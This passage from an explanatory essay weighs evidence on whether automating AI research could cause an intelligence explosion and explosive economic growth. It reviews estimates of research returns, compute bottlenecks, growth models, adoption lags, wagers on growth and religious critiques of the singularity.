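Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9, far above the 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu used for the US economy. But the 90 per cent ranges are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last excludes a loop that fades.

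*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) uses these estimates to work out how fast progress could become. Its 22 authors include the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They average the three areas to get *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly the time software improvements now take to double the efficiency of training. Nine doublings then take about 17 months. By that time, a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

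A *λ* of 1.40 is hard to believe at face value. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, but economists normally expect *λ* to be 1 or below because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. If *λ* were 1 and *β* stayed the same, *r* would be 0.99 and progress would very slowly fade. Changing *λ* alone is not a proper correction, since both numbers come from the same data, but it shows that the result depends on the high value of *λ*.

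Chan and colleagues discuss several other problems. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers by the names on published papers, which may miss people in neighbouring fields. The number of chips also grew quickly throughout the period, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from extra computing power. On the other hand, most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training. Head counts may also undervalue a more capable system, since many mediocre researchers may never do the work of one genius.

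The size of the initial jump in effort is easier to estimate. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person one working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would be equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues say the figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than present ones.

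### Computing power for experiments

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham, whose work on feedback appears below, cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on the final training of its models. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, most of those researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

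Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far research labour can replace computing power. In their baseline model the two are good substitutes, so a company with enough AI researchers could manage with few extra chips. Their second model accounts for the growing computing power needed for experiments on leading systems. In that model the two are strong complements, like a taxi firm's drivers and cars, so extra AI researchers would be of little use without extra chips.

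The two versions give opposite answers, and better data on past spending would only partly settle which is right. The answer depends mainly on whether an idea for a large model has to be tested on one nearly as large. Some improvements give large gains only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives fairly small gains with little computing power, so a small test could easily have undervalued it. But researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI researchers might get better at this.

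Reducing the computing power each experiment needs would not necessarily remove the bottleneck. An algorithm that halves it also halves the computing power needed to train a leading model. If companies respond by training more ambitious models, the experiments have to become more ambitious too, and researchers wait as long as before to run them.

A shortage of data could ‌limit progress, as could a shortage of chips. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers have responded by letting models practise on problems with checkable answers, chiefly in mathematics and programming. This approach partly suits AI research, because an agent can change some code, run it and see whether training gets faster. It suits biology much less well, since checking an answer may require a slow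 and expensive experiment.

There may also be some research tasks that only people can do. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly and the other 10 per cent took as long as ever, research would be at most ten times faster. Running more copies of the same system would not speed up that last tenth, but a more capable system might be able to do some of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this distinction with two numbers. One is how much more research AI can do with each unit of computing power as technology improves, and the other is how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. The model leaves out experiments and training, so it doesn't settle the dispute over chips.

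### A singularity within six years

The loop described so far involves only software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds hardware and the rest of the economy. In the paper's model, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research and more computers. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns. Explosive here means that the growth rate keeps rising, not that it has reached 20 or 30 per cent.

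Whether an economy is past this threshold depends on the share of income that goes to workers, how strongly returns diminish in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector. Based on estimates from past data, the threshold is surprisingly low. If AI performed the same share of tasks in every sector, 13 per cent would be enough. At 8 per cent, the long-run growth rate would only double. Automating a task in hardware research counts about ten times as much as automating one in producing final goods, because returns in hardware research have diminished unusually slowly.

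In their most striking simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years.

The result relies on a formula in which more AI labour always raises output, however scarce human labour becomes. Under this formula, when AI does 5 per cent of a sector's tasks, a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises the sector's output by about 41 per cent, and a millionfold increase doubles it. If the sector instead needed all its tasks in fixed proportions, even unlimited AI labour would raise output by only about 5 per cent, once the displaced workers had moved to the remaining tasks.

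In their summary *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the economists acknowledge that bottlenecks of this kind are an important feature of AI and describe their result as "a statement about possibility". They also show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to stay ahead of the bottlenecks, though nobody has measured how fast AI is likely to do so. An economy only just past the threshold might still need many decades to reach explosive growth. The six-year figure therefore describes a favourable case with the main obstacle removed and is not a forecast. One of the four economists, Anton Korinek, now works at Anthropic but did the research at the University of Virginia.

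### Is the loop already sustaining itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines how strong the feedback is now. It tests for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up without any more people or chips from outside. The test multiplies three numbers, and the acceleration is self-sustaining if their product is greater than 1.

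- **Returns to research.** They put this at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They count chips as well as people as research effort.
- **The effect of better AI on research.** This is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. They have almost no direct evidence for it.
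- **The effect of better algorithms on AI.** Each time efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7, models gain roughly 6.5 points on the index.

The middle number must therefore be more than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent.

To see whether it does, the economists compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When 3.7 Sonnet came out, nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported in a company survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded. Reaching 15 per cent would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

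The true figure is probably below 9 per cent. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and a researcher who works four times as fast does not speed up the whole project fourfold if experiments take as long as before. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

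But this is an average over more than a year, and the effect seems to be growing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which were of almost no use to them. A loop that was too weak on average could be close to the threshold by now. Chan and colleagues cite this work and conclude that gains from newer systems are "likely approaching" the threshold.

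Passing the threshold would not guarantee a long acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt" in which AI improves only one part of the process. For example, if chips already run a calculation at half their maximum speed, research can at most double its speed. Once AI systems have used up such improvements, progress again depends on the parts they cannot improve. The acceleration could also be narrow. AI systems might become extremely good at optimizing algorithms and solving other problems with checkable answers, while their usefulness in most jobs grew no faster than before.

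In a note for METR, two of the economists, who work there, call their calculation a very loose first draft. They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". That conclusion is reasonable because their model's most important number is nearly unknown, but it gives little reason to expect the acceleration in any particular year.

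### How much AI research do AI systems do?

Most of the evidence comes from AI companies measuring themselves. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it approved in May 2026, compared with a few per cent in January 2025. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, Anthropic also estimates that the share of the company's research and development that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. This estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

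Neither figure measures how much faster research has become. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 35 per cent faster. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Counting code can be even more misleading, since engineers can produce eight times as many lines without making eight times as many discoveries.

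Anthropic has also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude's success rate on open-ended programming problems, where nobody specifies in advance what would count as a solution, rose from under 20 per cent in September 2025 to 76 per cent by May 2026. Here too, an AI system sorted the problems into categories.

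OpenAI's results are more mixed. GPT-6 still fails some of the company's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Flat results would be surprising if AI were already rapidly improving AI, though the tasks may cover only part of what researchers do.

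Independent tests are rare. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from unpublished work to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, but they fit the wider pattern, in which AI systems are much better at carrying out research than at producing results that experts accept.

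An earlier system did get a paper through peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, after generating the idea, running the experiments and writing the text. Workshops often have lower standards than the main conference, so this is better evidence that AI can complete the whole research process than that it can produce good research.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on systems that improve themselves. In nearly all of them, the system improves against a fixed standard and people check the outcome. Self-training works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can verify the answer, and less well where it cannot. People still choose which problems to work on. However, the survey covers only published research, and the leading companies don't publish much of their most advanced work.

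Those companies could settle some of the questions without giving away secrets. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research, and what share of their technical advances AI systems produce. The best test of the chip bottleneck would be to randomly assign some teams more AI labour and others more computing power. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

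## Would very capable AI transform the economy quickly?

Even if AI systems took over AI research and improved very fast, the economy would grow much faster only if they also helped produce far more of what people buy. Growth theory allows for this, but many economists expect slower change, because some work will still depend on people and because firms take years to reorganize around a new technology.

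### Machines that replace workers

The usual starting point is a model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. In a simple version, yearly output *Y* is

*Y* = *A* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3)

where *K* is capital (machines, buildings and so on), *L* is the number of workers and *A* is the level of technology. Doubling the capital without adding workers raises output by only 26 per cent, because the same people have to run twice as many machines. As capital accumulates, each new machine adds less, until the economy spends all its savings on replacing what wears out. After that, output per worker grows only if technology improves.

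Now suppose machines could do everything that workers do. Factories can build machines, so the economy can double both of its inputs, and output doubles too. Diminishing returns to capital disappear. Output is then proportional to the stock of machines, and the growth rate is

*g* = *s* × *a* − *d*

where *s* is the share of output that people invest, *a* is the yearly output from a dollar's worth of machines, and *d* is the share of machines that wears out each year. None of these has to fall as the economy gets bigger. Moll and Imas get a growth explosion from a version of Solow's model much like the one they teach undergraduates, and they stress that nothing in standard theory keeps growth in single digits.

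Replacing workers with AI is not enough by itself to make the economy grow by 30 per cent a year. If people invest 20 per cent of output and 5 per cent of machines wear out each year, that growth requires each dollar of machines to produce $1.75 a year. A dollar of American capital now produces roughly 40 cents a year, which would give growth of only 3 per cent. To reach 30 per cent, AI workers would have to be very cheap compared with what they produce.

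Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that very capable AI could make the economy grow by about 30 per cent a year, even without further technological progress. They guess that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, and calculate that hardware of that speed cost about $15,000 when they wrote in 2023. In their model, an economy with AI workers at that price would need to invest a fifth of its output to grow that fast, and delays of a few years in building the machines would make little difference. If an AI worker cost $150,000 instead, the economy would have to invest all its output. The estimate also assumes software that uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does, which nobody has yet written.

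They add that growth could be explosive for a while even if it later returned to normal. A tenfold rise in output over ten years means annual growth of 26 per cent.

### Half the work done instantly

In a paper first circulated in 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the main reason to doubt that very capable AI would transform the economy quickly. AI could in principle replace people even in producing ideas, but the sectors hardest to improve still limit growth, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes their argument.

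Suppose a building firm has 100 workers. Fifty draw plans and do paperwork, fifty build, and the firm finishes ten houses a year. Then AI starts doing all the planning and paperwork instantly. If the firm can retrain its office staff as builders, it has 100 builders and finishes twenty houses a year. Faster planning software can't raise output any further. If the office staff can't learn to build, the firm still finishes ten.

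The same holds for an economy in which half of all work becomes instantaneous and the other half is unchanged and indispensable. Once workers have moved to the unchanged half, output doubles and then stops rising. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings, where making writers a hundred times faster may only double the economy's size. The economist William Baumol described the underlying problem in the 1960s. When productivity rises in one sector and not in another, the slow sector takes up a growing share of spending.

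Doubling output would still be a very large change. Over ten years, it would mean growth of 7 per cent a year, more than three times the usual American rate. Growth would then fall back unless AI took over more of the remaining work. Most of the gain would come from automating the last few tasks, because output would be ten times its original level if AI took over 90 per cent of all work, and a hundred times if it took over 99 per cent.

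Computers are a real example of this. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), a talk to Stanford alumni, Charles Jones says he carries about 100 million times more transistors in his pocket than he could have in the early 1970s. Yet computing still accounts for only a few per cent of American income, because its price fell about as fast as its use rose. People's lives have not improved nearly as much as the number of transistors has grown, since people need many things that transistors cannot provide.

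### How far can one task stand in for another?

The building firm is an extreme case because it needs plans and builders in fixed proportions. In most of the economy, people can make do with more of one thing and less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, no substitution is possible. When σ is below 1, every task is still indispensable, and when it is 1 or above, an unlimited amount of a single task would make output infinite.

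Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out what happens if AI makes some tasks infinitely productive and everything else stays as it was, including where people work. If those tasks account for a share *s* of the economy's costs, output multiplies by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table applies this to four shares. Each figure is the number of times output multiplies.

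| Share of the economy automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent (about the size of software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (half of all paid labour) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95 per cent | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

If σ is 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country about 2 per cent richer. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, and at that value even unlimited amounts of most office work would raise output by less than a fifth. One recent estimate for capital and labour puts σ at 0.4 to 0.5. By contrast, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues used a formula with σ equal to 1 in the simulation where output becomes infinite within six years.

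The right value may depend on how long people have to adjust. A builder who is short of bricklayers can do little about it this month, but could switch to factory-made walls within ten years. Estimates from past data may therefore be too low for a forecast that covers decades. The bottom row of the table shows how much that would matter.

### Two simulations of the next fifty years

Jones and Tonetti find that better machines have raised American productivity mainly because firms kept giving them new tasks. They estimate that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, the country would have lost 87 per cent of its growth in total factor productivity between then and 2023, even with machines improving as fast as they did.

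To get this figure, they needed to know which tasks firms had automated and when. No such records exist, so they asked ChatGPT, and they call the result their "heroic measurement". Using ChatGPT's answers, they estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kinds of tasks. If firms automated at half the rate ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 percentage points.

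They then simulate the future twice. In the first simulation, machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950. Growth rises to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, every machine improves as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030, approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. By his talk in May, Jones had raised the second simulation's growth rates to 7.3 per cent in 2030 and 13 per cent in 2040.

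Neither simulation is a forecast. The faster one starts in 2020 with growth at more than twice the actual rate, and the economy is already well behind it. In the slower one, growth eventually approaches 19 per cent a year, but not within the lifetime of anyone now alive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) concludes that AI could change many jobs a great deal while total growth looks unremarkable for years.

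People who expect faster growth think the model leaves out what is new about AI. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) notes that a growth economist would have recognized all the model's parts ten years ago. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves every task at once, so researchers cannot concentrate on the tasks that slow down the rest. It also has no digital workers whose number can grow, and no separate feedback loop in which AI improves AI. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, mostly because it predicts earlier automation than Jones is willing to assume.

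Coey's point about research is a good one, because the more a bottleneck costs the economy, the more money someone can make by removing it. But a large reward does not guarantee that anyone will succeed. Americans have complained about the cost of building for decades, yet the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found in 2023 that output per construction worker had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1970.

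### Acemoglu's four shares

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT and a Nobel laureate, took a more direct approach in 2024. If AI cuts the cost of some tasks, the economy's productivity rises by roughly the size of the saving times those tasks' share of the economy. He therefore multiplied four numbers to get the gain in total factor productivity over ten years:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent

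That is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got a gain ten times larger. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy in tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
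| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

No single input explains the gap. Aghion and Bunel are more optimistic on every line, and the differences multiply.

Some of Acemoglu's inputs now look low. His 23 per cent comes from research on computer vision, which is only one kind of AI. His 27 per cent is the average of two early experiments, one with professionals writing documents with ChatGPT and the other with customer-service agents, both using systems far weaker than today's. Newer estimates by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues use a related formula and cover three scenarios for the six years to 2030. The productivity gain is 0.7 per cent in the modest scenario, 3.1 per cent in the substantial one and 13.4 per cent in the extreme one. The extreme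 scenario assumes that AI can affect half of all tasks, that firms use it for 60 per cent of the work in those tasks, and that it more than doubles productivity where they use it.

Acemoglu's formula could not produce explosive growth whatever numbers went into it. Even if AI affected every task, every task were worth automating and the cost fell to nothing, the formula would give a one-time gain equal to the labour share, which is less than 60 per cent. The formula is an approximation for small changes, and it covers only cheaper production of things people already make, not new products or faster research. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* lists whether AI can automate innovation as one of three questions that divide Acemoglu from Korinek, whose scenarios elsewhere reach growth of 18 per cent a year. Acemoglu's figure is therefore a reasonable estimate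 of what the AI of 2024 would do if it improved little, but it does not rule out explosive growth.

In *Del auge de la IA al colapso económico*, Ian Goldin of Oxford University makes a simpler calculation of the same type. He thinks AI could raise output in manufacturing, law and banking, which he estimates make up about 20 per cent of the British and American economies. Doubling productivity there would raise total output by only 20 per cent. He expects almost no effect on child care, elderly care, construction or hospitality. That last expectation is plausible for chatbots but assumes robots will not get much better.

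### Objections without numbers

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and people's preference for goods and services from other people. They found that many "lack quantitative specificity". For instance, people who argue that physical limits will prevent explosive growth rarely say how fast those limits would let the economy grow. Growth capped at 40 per cent a year would still be explosive.

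They take regulation more seriously, but doubt it could hold growth down for long, since most countries would have to agree on it and keep enforcing it while AI became cheaper to build. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but warn against much confidence in that figure because it relies on applying growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. Tom Davidson had earlier put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 per cent, assuming developers build sufficiently advanced AI.

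In 2023 it was fair to complain that the bottleneck objection had not been quantified. Jones and Tonetti have since quantified it, though their estimates for half the economy range from a 35 per cent gain to an eightfold one. The review's even odds of explosive growth cover more than seventy years, which is compatible with a very small chance in the next ten, so it gives only limited support to people who expect explosive growth in the 2030s.

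FAI's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticizes the forecast by citing the historian Ian Morris, who observed that a century of ordinary 3.5 per cent growth would make the world economy about thirty times bigger, and that the resources people use now couldn't support that. At 30 per cent growth, the same increase would take thirteen years. Much of the extra output could be software, medicine or entertainment, which need little material, but the AI workers would need chips, power stations and robots, all built within those thirteen years.

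### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that an explosion is possible in theory. In their view, growth above 10 per cent in the next ten to fifteen years would need five things to be true together:

1. **Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.** It cannot stop at programming and other office work.
2. **People keep spending heavily on what AI produces.** Their money must not drift towards work too messy to automate, services that people value because a human provides them, or goods that depend on scarce materials.
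3. **Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.** If automation cut most people's wages, firms might expect too few customers to be worth building for.
4. **AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.**
5. **Technology itself improves explosively because AI does the research.**

The second condition is the least obvious. Statisticians weight each product in GDP roughly by what people spend on it, so once a product becomes almost free, it soon counts for almost nothing. Suppose a third of spending goes on things AI produces, their output grows by 30 per cent a year, and everything else grows by 1 per cent. The economy then grows by nearly 11 per cent a year. If falling prices shrink those things' share of spending to 5 per cent, the economy grows by only about 2.5 per cent, even though their output is growing as fast as before.

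If the five conditions were independent and each had a 60 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about 8 per cent. But they aren't independent. AI good enough to take over research would probably also help engineers build better robots, which would widen automation. And not every condition is strictly necessary. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth reaches 30 per cent with no technological progress at all, provided that AI workers are cheap and can do everything. The argument depends mostly on the first two conditions, which restate the problem of bottlenecks.

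Moll and Imas suggest that people in the AI industry overestimate growth because they generalize from their surroundings. A programmer who has watched software take over most of their job in two years may expect the same for nurses and plumbers. Moll and Imas point out that even their own baseline of 4 to 5 per cent growth would be enormous.

### A bet at four to one

In August 2026 Moll bet money on his view, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15 per cent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Measuring from the previous peak means that a recovery from a deep recession doesn't count. Only human beings count as persons, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

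The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $60,000 on fast growth against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. At those odds, someone should bet on fast growth if they think its chance is above 20 per cent, so the three need not believe that they will probably win. They may want a chance higher than 20 per cent before betting, because extra money would be worth less to them in a country that had suddenly become much richer.

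The bet's threshold is also high enough that Moll could win even if his article with Imas were badly wrong, as it would be if American output per person grew by 12 per cent in 2032. Amodei's forecast of 10 to 15 per cent could come true without the fast-growth side winning.

In an older bet, Matthew Barnett wagered against Ted Sanders that by 2043 either world output or world energy use would rise at least 30 per cent above its previous yearly peak. In Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan says he will probably lose an earlier bet with Barnett about how fast AI would improve, but he is still ready to bet against Barnett on growth.

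### Dynamos and digital workers

All of this concerns what AI could do once firms used it fully, which may take a long time. The standard example is the slow electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David compared in 1990 with the spread of computers. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but electricity supplied only about half of their mechanical power by around 1919.

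David explained why owners took so long to rearrange their factories around the motors. They had little reason to scrap a working steam engine, and the new layout worked best on a single storey, so it had to wait until firms replaced their old buildings. Engineers and architects had to learn how to design such factories, and power became cheap only as large regional utilities grew. Once these conditions were met in the 1920s, the spread of motors accounted for about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity. Jones gives the more recent example of self-driving cars, which completed a desert race in 2005, though most cars still have drivers more than twenty years later.

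Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, built a general argument on cases like these in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which had large effects on the world, but over several decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products, and argue that fast progress in methods does little to speed up adoption. Hospitals, banks and courts adopt new tools slowly because mistakes there can do serious harm, and a system that usually gets a task right may still be too unreliable to use. They also distinguish trying a technology from relying on it. In a 2024 survey, about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it helped with at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

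Critics reply that businesses can adopt AI without new buildings. Anyone with a phone could use ChatGPT in the week it came out, whereas a factory owner in 1890 needed physical equipment such as a dynamo to use electricity. In a 2025 response to the essay, Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, pointed out that people in cautious professions, including doctors, were already using chatbots without waiting for their employers to introduce them. Korinek writes in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

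The two sides partly have different kinds of AI in mind. If AI remains a tool, David's account fits it well, because firms will get the full benefit only after they have reorganized their work. If AI can take over a whole job, read the company's files and ask colleagues when something is unclear, a firm could employ it much as it would a person, and might even ask it to plan the reorganization. Moll and Imas deny that AI is like adding a million new workers to the economy, and they are right about today's systems, which usually do only parts of a job. AI that could do whole jobs would spread faster, but it would still need permission to practise medicine, and somebody would have to be liable for its mistakes.

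Jones (2026) expects the next 25 to 30 years to fall between two extremes, AI as "normal technology" and a dramatic acceleration, though he considers both possible. If AI eventually removes almost all the bottlenecks, he thinks growth could exceed 5 per cent a year. These views come from *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of a journal article based on the same research as his talk. Jones finished the article before Anthropic approached him about a job, and he has been working there, on leave from Stanford, since the end of June.

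### What shows up in the statistics

Economic growth was not explosive in the autumn of 2026. In October, Goldin put American growth at about 2 per cent, close to its average over the past 150 years. Fast growth could still come, since electricity also did little for productivity in 1900 but raised it later.

A useful effect can also be too small to detect in productivity statistics. Suppose people use AI for 5 per cent of their working hours and get 50 per cent more done in those hours. Output then rises by about 2.5 per cent. If that rise is spread over three years, it adds about 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which often varies by more than that for unrelated reasons.

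Economists therefore rely heavily on projections. *"AI로 향후 10년간 노동생산성 연 1.8%P 상승"…화이트칼라 타격* (권 2026), a Korean report on the American Economic Association's annual meeting in January, gives two. Matthias Schief of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimated that AI could add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to US total factor productivity growth over ten years. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, calculated that using the AI models of the time throughout the economy would add 1.8 points a year to growth in output per hour. He said this might be too high, because it could underrate bottlenecks, or too low, because the models would improve. The two figures measure different kinds of productivity, and McCrory's assumes complete adoption. Even so, adding his 1.8 points to normal growth gives roughly 4 per cent, which is close to Moll and Imas's baseline and far below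 explosive growth.

At the same meeting, Kristina McElheran of the University of Toronto presented evidence from American manufacturers. At first, firms that used AI heavily became about 1.3 per cent less productive as they changed their staffing, held more stock and installed robots. Those that survived went on to have higher sales, employment and productivity. This is what we would expect from David's account, but the later figures exclude firms that failed, which makes the recovery look better than it was.

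Evidence on jobs is mixed. According to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*, no study up to July had found a significant effect of AI on the overall labour market. A Federal Reserve Board study found that growth in programming jobs had nearly halved since the launch of ChatGPT, leaving about 500,000 fewer jobs than expected after three years. But the study cautions against reading that figure as a count of lost jobs, and another study dates the start of the slump to early 2022, months before ChatGPT launched.

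The U.S. Federal Reserve is preparing for more than one outcome. EconoTimes' *Warsh Says AI Could Lift U.S. Growth but Warns of Economic Risks* (2026) reports that Fed chair Kevin Warsh told a conference on 16 November that the bank had brought in AI experts. The Fed's scenarios range from higher productivity with nearly full employment to a rise in unemployment.

### Have economists changed their minds?

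In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a statement warning that AI could cause a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time. Acemoglu signed it two years after estimating that AI would add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity. The effect he and the other signatories warned of would be hundreds of times larger than that estimate.

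Acemoglu's signature does not mean that he now expects explosive growth. The statement says that AI "may" become radically more powerful over the next decade and that this "could" transform the economy, but it gives no growth rate. Someone who gave explosive growth a 5 per cent chance could honestly sign it. In his comment for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Acemoglu wrote about redirecting AI so that it benefits workers. The statement does show that many leading economists now think the possibility is worth preparing for.

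A stronger claim came out of a Brown University conference honouring the economist Peter Howitt. HeadTopics' *Economistas revisan proyecciones de crecimiento por inteligencia artificial* reports that most economists who study the question systematically now regard "exponential" growth as a realistic scenario, whereas a year earlier they expected only small gains. The article presumably uses "exponential" to mean explosive. It is weak evidence of what most economists believe, because it is unsigned, cites no survey, and names only one speaker at the conference, Jones.

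The figures it attributes to Jones are more informative, if it reports them correctly. In his moderate simulation, American growth now rises from 2.1 per cent in 2020 to 3.2 per cent in 2050 and 4.8 per cent in 2075, compared with the 2.5 per cent he and Tonetti gave for 2075 in March. Even so, output per person in 2050 is only 15 per cent above the present trend, and growth does not explode until about 2150.

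## Are these expectations a form of religion?

Some critics pay little attention to the growth models or the computing data. They think that people who expect a singularity are expressing an old religious hope in technical language. These critics make four charges: the belief descends from Christianity, it has the structure of an apocalypse, people hold it because they want it to be true, and they have no evidence for it. Some of these charges could be right and others wrong, and only some, if true, would make rapid change less likely.

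### The rapture of the nerds

Many American evangelicals expect the Rapture, in which Christ lifts living believers up to heaven and leaves everyone else behind. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* quotes a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) who speaks of "the Rapture for nerds". The phrase, usually as "the Rapture of the nerds", became a standard way to mock the singularity, although in MacLeod's novel the nerds turn out to be right. The novelist Cory Doctorow, who later co-wrote *The Rapture of the Nerds*, introduces an interview with Kurzweil in *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device* by admitting that he cannot tell whether the singularity is a technical belief system or a spiritual one.

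First Things' *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common* argues that believers in either event expect it at a particular moment, accept it on faith, and hope it will defeat death. Similarities like these are easy to find, since a total eclipse also happens at a particular moment and a cancer drug also offers hope against death. In *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, Singularity Utopia (2011) objects that sharing a trait doesn't make two things the same, just as a car isn't a cheetah because both are fast.

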